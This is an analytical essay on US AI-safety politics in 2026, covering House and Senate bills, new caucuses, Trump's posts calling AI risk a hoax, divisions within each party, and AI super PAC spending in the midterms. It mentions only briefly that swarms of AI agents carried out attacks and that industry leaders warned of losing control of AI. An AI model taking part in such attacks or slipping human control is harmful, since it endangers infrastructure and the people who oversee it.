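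Ten House members asked House leaders for immediate action on AI in a September 16 letter. Representative Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) lists seven Democrats and three Republicans: Obernolte, Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania. The members wrote that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. They asked for stronger oversight, security and transparency, but not a pause.

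When Congress returned on September 14, the House had four working days left before a six-week recess for the election campaign. Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote that week on a narrow bill about data centers and signaled that no broader AI bill would reach the floor. Members can collect 218 signatures on a discharge petition to force a vote against the Speaker's wishes, but they must then wait seven legislative days, which was too long to force a vote before the recess. The House left without voting on any of the safety bills.

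Solender points out that Congress is most likely to pass large bipartisan laws after a crisis, and cites the 2022 gun safety law. The Senate passed it a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Fifteen Republicans voted for it, and the president wanted to sign it. The comparison helps explain why September 2026 was different. The AI agents' attacks had hurt nobody, the president dismissed the danger, and most of the alarm was about what might happen years later.

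The episode is good evidence that members of both parties will respond to a warning, and that a few Republicans will do so even when Trump calls it a hoax. It is weaker evidence of how the other Republicans would have voted, because Johnson's decision meant that about 200 of them in the House did not have to choose between the president and a safety bill.

In these months, the federal government acted through the executive branch rather than through legislation. In early August, the administration introduced a voluntary pre-release security review for advanced models, but its terms were unclear and industry observers doubted it would have much force, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). On September 29, leading AI companies signed an accord with the White House, and Obernolte and Trahan responded in a joint statement listed in Representative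 Jay Obernolte's *Press Releases*.

### Select committees and caucuses

Many congressional committees share responsibility for AI, including those for commerce, science, energy and national security. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI in September, and Lieu privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. A chamber creates a select committee for a particular subject, often to investigate rather than to write laws. Most people who spoke to Solender thought the idea had wide support, though some members worried that it would take work from their own committees. Hakeem Jeffries had not decided whether to create one if Democrats won the House. Slotkin's joint committee would include members of both chambers.

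A select committee could greatly improve legislation. The House Democrat who doubted Coxon liked the idea because other committees' staff would no longer have to learn so much about AI. But a vote to create the committee would be weak evidence of support for any particular law, because members can agree to study a danger while disagreeing about what to do.

Caucuses are even easier to create, but they can't hold official hearings or send a bill to the floor. In September, the South Carolina Republican Russell Fry and Subramanyam announced an Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses. The caucus also planned to start work on a federal framework. On September 24, leaders of the older Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a group of moderates from both parties, wrote to Trump as he met Xi Jinping. They wanted the two countries to coordinate on testing AI and reporting incidents, and asked for clear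 consequences for AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. Such a letter is easy to sign, but it shows some Republican interest in working with China on safety.

The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which began on November 19, is the first in Congress to focus on AI safety. Including its three chairs, it started with 21 Democrats (about 10% of those in the House) and eight Republicans (about 4%). Three of the Republicans are from Utah, which has only four House seats. Utah's Republicans seem unusually open to regulating AI, and Fiefia's victory fits that pattern.

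The caucus plans to endorse bipartisan bills and to have developers and outside experts brief members soon after a serious incident, according to Rep. George Whitesides's office. Such briefings could be useful, because in September many members were trying to understand the problem and respond to it in the same week.

Its membership reflects the range of opinion within the cause. Lofgren, Khanna and Peters all joined, although each had urged Newsom to veto California's 2024 bill. The lead sponsors of the kill-switch bill and the Frontier Act are members, but two of the Frontier Act's three Republican sponsors, Franklin and Houchin, are not on the founding list. The members could probably agree on incident reports and some form of testing, but probably not on a pause.

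All the federal bills will expire when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Frontier Act may come back in a different form. On the day the caucus began, Broadband Breakfast reported, Trahan published a new summary that calls for "floor preemption", which means the federal rules would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. Someone would still have to decide which state laws were stronger. The change should make the bill more attractive to Democrats and safety groups. But companies would lose the single national standard they wanted in return for accepting federal rules, and the bill could lose some of the Republicans it needs to pass the Senate.

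## Presidents, party leaders and the 2026 elections

Presidents and candidates have more at stake over AI than poll respondents or a bill's co-sponsors, so their choices are better evidence of how much each party cares about it. A president who signs an order has to make agencies carry it out, and a candidate who takes a side on AI can lose an election over it.

### From Biden's order to Trump's

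Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023. It required developers to report their largest training runs and told federal agencies to write standards for testing models. The Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to do much of the work on those standards.

Republicans turned the order into a party issue within a year. In their 2024 platform, they called it "dangerous" and promised to repeal it, saying it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on developers. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office and, three days later, told his staff to write a plan for American dominance in AI.

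*Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that the Trump administration published in July 2025, is mostly about removing regulations, building data centers faster and selling American AI abroad. But it also recommends that the government test frontier models for national security risks and fund research into how models work and how to control them. A month earlier, the administration had renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept its testers working.

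On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their models to the federal government for a security review. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes the review as voluntary. The pre-release review that the administration introduced in August appears to have grown out of this order.

Biden required companies to report some of the same information that Trump only asks them to share voluntarily. Neither president gave officials the power to halt a model. Republicans who support compulsory testing are therefore asking Trump to go one step beyond his own policy, while those who support a pause are asking him to reverse it.

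### The hoax posts

On September 13, the day after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins." He said "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that," but blamed "negative forces" for raising the subject, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026).

He was much blunter on his Truth Social network the next day. "I am the Hoax Buster," he wrote, dismissing the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World." RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he compared the fear to warnings about climate change. He also called efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026).

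Trump came closer to making an argument in one of the posts, which Solender links to. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and predicted that AI and data centers would do more for the economy than oil, gold or the internet. He also wrote that Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. That claim is hard to reconcile with Xi's public calls for shared rules.

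A reasonable answer to Trump's question about industry leaders is that companies caught in a race can want rules that also bind their rivals, and that the rules Amodei proposed would cost Anthropic money without bankrupting it.

The rest of the post may matter more politically. In it, Trump grouped the fear of AI with the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. His supporters already have firm opinions about those events, so the comparison is a very clear party cue that worrying about AI is something his enemies do.

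His administration has been less dismissive in practice. On September 29, the day leading companies signed their accord with the White House, Trump met AI executives and called for "tremendous self-regulation," according to Raw Story's *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI* (2026). Trump's policies are consistent with a belief that AI helps hackers but will never take over the world. If that is his view, warnings about loss of control are unlikely to persuade him, but evidence that foreign hackers or terrorists could misuse a model might.

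### What Republicans disagree about

Speaker Mike Johnson made the standard argument against government action when he told CNN in September, "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us." He also warned that hurried regulation would make the United States lose the race. NPR reports that he supports some guardrails but thinks companies should be responsible for safety.

Technology investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" because AI would prevent deaths. This is the strongest form of the argument about delayed cures. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, owns stakes in many AI companies, so he would lose money if regulation made them less valuable, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

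Senator Josh Hawley doesn't think AI companies can police themselves. In a September letter asking for a vote on their testing bill, he and Richard Blumenthal wrote that attacks by swarms of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such agents could do.

Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term who now hosts a political podcast, objects mainly to the AI companies' power. He said in September that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore" (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). He also said Congress would take too long, so restrictions would "have to be executive action." That would require an order from Trump, who had called the danger a hoax the day before Bannon spoke.

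Bannon is at least as hostile to China as Johnson is. He wants to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home. Republicans in both camps therefore regard China as the main rival, but they disagree about whether the United States can restrain its own companies and still compete with China.

The populists are prominent, but they control little in Congress. Bannon holds no office, and Hawley can't schedule a vote. Newsweek scored every member of Congress from one (an AI skeptic) to five (a booster), and the results were largely mixed across party lines, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). The exception was data centers, on which Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The scores depend on Newsweek's judgment, but a gap that large probably reflects a real difference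 between the parties.

### What Democrats disagree about

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, told reporters that if the AI companies' own leaders acknowledge that they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced products. Roll Call reports that he fears a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. Greg Casar, his partner on the bill to ban superintelligence, said that relying on voluntary commitments "is not how this works in any other industry."

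Support for a pause has spread beyond the two of them. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts senator also on the party's left, backed one on September 16. Elissa Slotkin's call in December is more surprising because she is a former CIA analyst who is usually near the party's center. She is also close to Bannon on chip sales to China.

A larger group appears to want binding rules without a halt. It includes Lori Trahan, Ted Lieu, most of the Democrats who have sponsored bills with Republicans and, as far as his public statements show, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked in September for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards." That is less than a treaty to stop development, which would also need inspections.

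Some Democrats doubt the warnings, including a senior House member who thought the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon was wrong. Others are friendly to the industry. Ritchie Torres of New York scored 3.4 on Newsweek's scale and was the only Democrat to receive more than $1 million from groups that promote AI.

Most Democrats who have spoken up about AI safety want some compulsory rules but disagree about how strict they should be. Republicans are still arguing about whether to have any. A bill for mandatory testing would therefore unite most Democrats and divide Republicans, while a bill for a pause would divide both parties.

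### The people who signed and spoke together

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence had one of the most politically mixed lists of supporters in the AI safety debate. Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed it, as did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and formerly the country's top military officer. Other signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry and Meghan. The Future of Life Institute now counts more than 134,000 signatures.

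The best-known American political figures on the list were former officials and broadcasters, who don't vote on bills or face elections. Their support shows that a conservative or a liberal can favor prohibiting superintelligence without abandoning their other beliefs, but it is weak evidence of what either party would do in Congress.

In March 2026, the institute organized a broader statement, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), with 33 principles. Bengio, Bannon, Rice, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and 904 other people signed it, along with 313 organizations. One principle repeats the earlier statement's conditional ban on superintelligence. Another forbids systems designed to "autonomously self-improve," which would rule out full recursive self-improvement. Most of the others cover everyday matters, such as children's safety, privacy, jobs and companies' legal responsibility for harm.

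A long list attracts more supporters because each can sign for a different reason. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, endorsed only the "spirit" of the principles and added a statement about workers' rights. Four months before the declaration appeared, Suleyman announced a team at Microsoft to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence." He presumably thinks his project can meet the declaration's conditions, but many other signatories would want it stopped until he had shown that it can.

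The institute was also preparing for the elections. In the same month it began an advertising campaign costing up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026). All five states had Senate elections that year.

On September 15, the institute held the Pro-Human Assembly, a day-long conference in Washington. Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes* that several hundred people attended. Sanders and Bannon headlined the event. The other speakers included the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, clergy of several denominations, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Curi (2026) reported beforehand, in *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, that Coxon would also take part. No Republican leader in Congress appears to have spoken.

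The organizers wanted Congress to move faster, but the speakers did not unite behind a bill. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. "When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes," he said. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology.

These demands conflict in practice, because Washington would probably have to offer China access to chips to get a treaty. Sanders and Bannon also both needed Trump's help, but Sanders called the president's "ignorance" about AI "truly embarrassing," while Bannon was asking him to use his powers. They agree that AI is dangerous and that a few companies have too much power. That may be enough for a joint campaign against those companies, but not yet for a law.

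### What the AI super PACs spent

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 campaign, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), which used a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Two rival networks spent most of the money.

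**Leading the Future** wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. It began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million together. It supports Democrats through a group called Think Big and Republicans through American Mission.

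Public First wants stronger AI safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Its Jobs and Democracy arm supports Democrats, and its Defending Our Values arm supports Republicans.

Companies or their investors paid for a large part of both networks' campaigns. The networks disagreed over how much to regulate the industry, but neither campaigned for a halt. Voters who wanted one had no well-funded super PAC on their side.

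Most of the money went to primaries. The two networks spent $50.7 million on them, according to the analysis of federal filings in Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). About 42% of that went to the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

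The networks spent much less in the general election. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, by Sledge's count. Leading the Future spent about $10 million after the primaries, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). It also paid more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group says this broke the disclosure rules. The filings may not fully show where the money went.

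Rouhandeh found that groups promoting AI had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. Groups skeptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Both sides thus treated Republicans as somewhat more favorable to the industry, but the groups promoting AI still spent more than a third of their money on Democrats.

### How their candidates did

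The table lists seven competitive races in which the two networks spent money. It draws on Sataua's results and those in White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Candidate who benefited | Network and amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future and an allied group, $4.8 million | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
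| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First, $274,000 | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future, $260,000 | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (R) | Public First, $857,000 | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future, $590,000 | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future, $509,000 in her primary | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% |
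| Colorado, 8th District | Manny Rutinel (D) | Public First, $600,000 against his opponent | Won |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First, $960,000 in his primary | Lost |

*Percentages are from counts on the day after the election. White gives a lower figure for South Carolina, nearly $4.1 million.*

Party explains these results better than AI does. Democrats won all six races in which they had a candidate, whichever network had helped. Nebraska had no Democratic candidate, and Ricketts faced an independent. Florida is the clearest case. The network that wants light regulation supported the Democrat, the network that wants safeguards supported the Republican, and the Democrat won, as Democrats did in almost every close race.

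A third group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, spent about $2 million in total supporting Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, all of whom lost. White reports that the group's Kansas advertisement promoted AI and warned that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would try to regulate it "for their benefit."

White also calculated that cryptocurrency and AI groups together had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. More than $64 million of the losing total was cryptocurrency money in one Ohio Senate race, so these figures don't show that AI money fared badly.

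Data centers affected the campaign more visibly than superintelligence did. In South Carolina, the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" and used the industry's spending against her, evidently thinking the attack would work in a conservative state. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win.

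The best electoral evidence comes from ballot measures, where people vote on a question instead of a candidate. Stan reported that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 measures on the night of the midterms. In June, Monterey Park, California, had become what is believed to be the first city to ban them permanently by ballot. Such measures tend to appear where residents have already organized against a project, so the 40 of 41 result probably exaggerates national opposition. The measures also concern electricity, water, noise and land, so a person can vote against a nearby data center without objecting to a more powerful model trained elsewhere.

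### Why winning proves so little

A super PAC can easily get a high success rate without changing any results. Suppose it supports 50 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and 10 who each have a 50% chance. It can expect 49 of the first group and five of the second to win, a success rate of 90%, even if its money has no effect. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy. It also earns the gratitude of people who will soon be in Congress, which may matter more to the donors than the election itself.

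The money may also be too small to matter. Public First spent $274,000 to help Ricketts in Nebraska, while cryptocurrency groups spent $13.5 million against his opponent, almost 50 times as much, so his victory is not evidence that voters wanted AI safeguards.

Political advertising has a weak effect on general elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that the average effect on voters' choice of candidate was zero. They found effects in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. The networks' decision to spend most of their money on primaries is consistent with that pattern.

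Even in a primary, an advertisement may not be about the donor's real concern. Some of Leading the Future's advertisements against Bores attacked his past work for Palantir, a software company that supplies the immigration authorities, rather than his AI law. Bores's defeat can't count as a rejection of AI safety, because Lasher also campaigned on it and Bores's side spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future.

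Losses are just as hard to interpret. Andrews beat Graham by 4.4 percentage points, so AI decided the race only if it made at least 2.2% of voters switch from Graham to Andrews. That is possible, but Trump carried South Carolina by about 18 points in 2024, so far more voters than that must have switched for other reasons or stayed home. Kansas, which Trump carried by about 16 points, also elected a Democratic senator, though AI groups spent only $81,000 there. A strong year for Democrats is enough to explain both results.

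No post-election survey appears to have asked people yet whether AI affected their vote and compared districts where AI was an issue with similar districts where it wasn't. Without such a survey, claims that AI decided the midterms are guesses, including those of Public First, which called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts."

The spending may still influence politicians, because a network with $100 million can frighten members of Congress who believe it might change a result, even if it never does. That fear should now be weaker. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Bores said the attacks on him "really served to elevate the issue of AI." After November, a Republican who wants to vote for testing requirements has somewhat less reason to fear the industry than before, but no less reason to fear Trump.

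### Which leaders support what

| Leader | Binding safety rules for frontier models | A halt |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, president | Prefers voluntary reviews and self-regulation | Opposed |
| Mike Johnson, Republican Speaker | Would leave safety to the companies | Opposed |
| John Thune, Republican Senate leader | Working on a bill with a Democrat | No known support |
| Chuck Schumer, Democratic Senate leader | Favors federal rules, and led the 2024 roadmap | No known support |
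| Hakeem Jeffries, Democratic House leader | Cites Trahan's work on safety rules | No known support |

Neither party's leaders support a halt. The Democratic leaders, and possibly Thune, support compulsory safety rules. The two Republicans who mattered most in 2026 do not, and one of them, Johnson, will lose control of the House floor in January.

Democratic leaders could still move toward a pause, since Slotkin has made the idea respectable closer to the party's center. But she criticized Republicans when she announced it, telling Popli that they "had their shot and they did absolutely nothing," even though she proposed a bipartisan committee in the same interview. Trump's hoax posts and the Kansas advertisement about Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had already presented restraint as something the other side wants. If leaders of both parties keep talking this way, a pause could gain support among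 Democrats but become harder to pass.

A law making Trump's security review compulsory is probably the measure most likely to win over both him and the Democrats. He already accepts that the government should examine models before release, and he could present the law as protection against hackers and China without conceding anything about an AI takeover.
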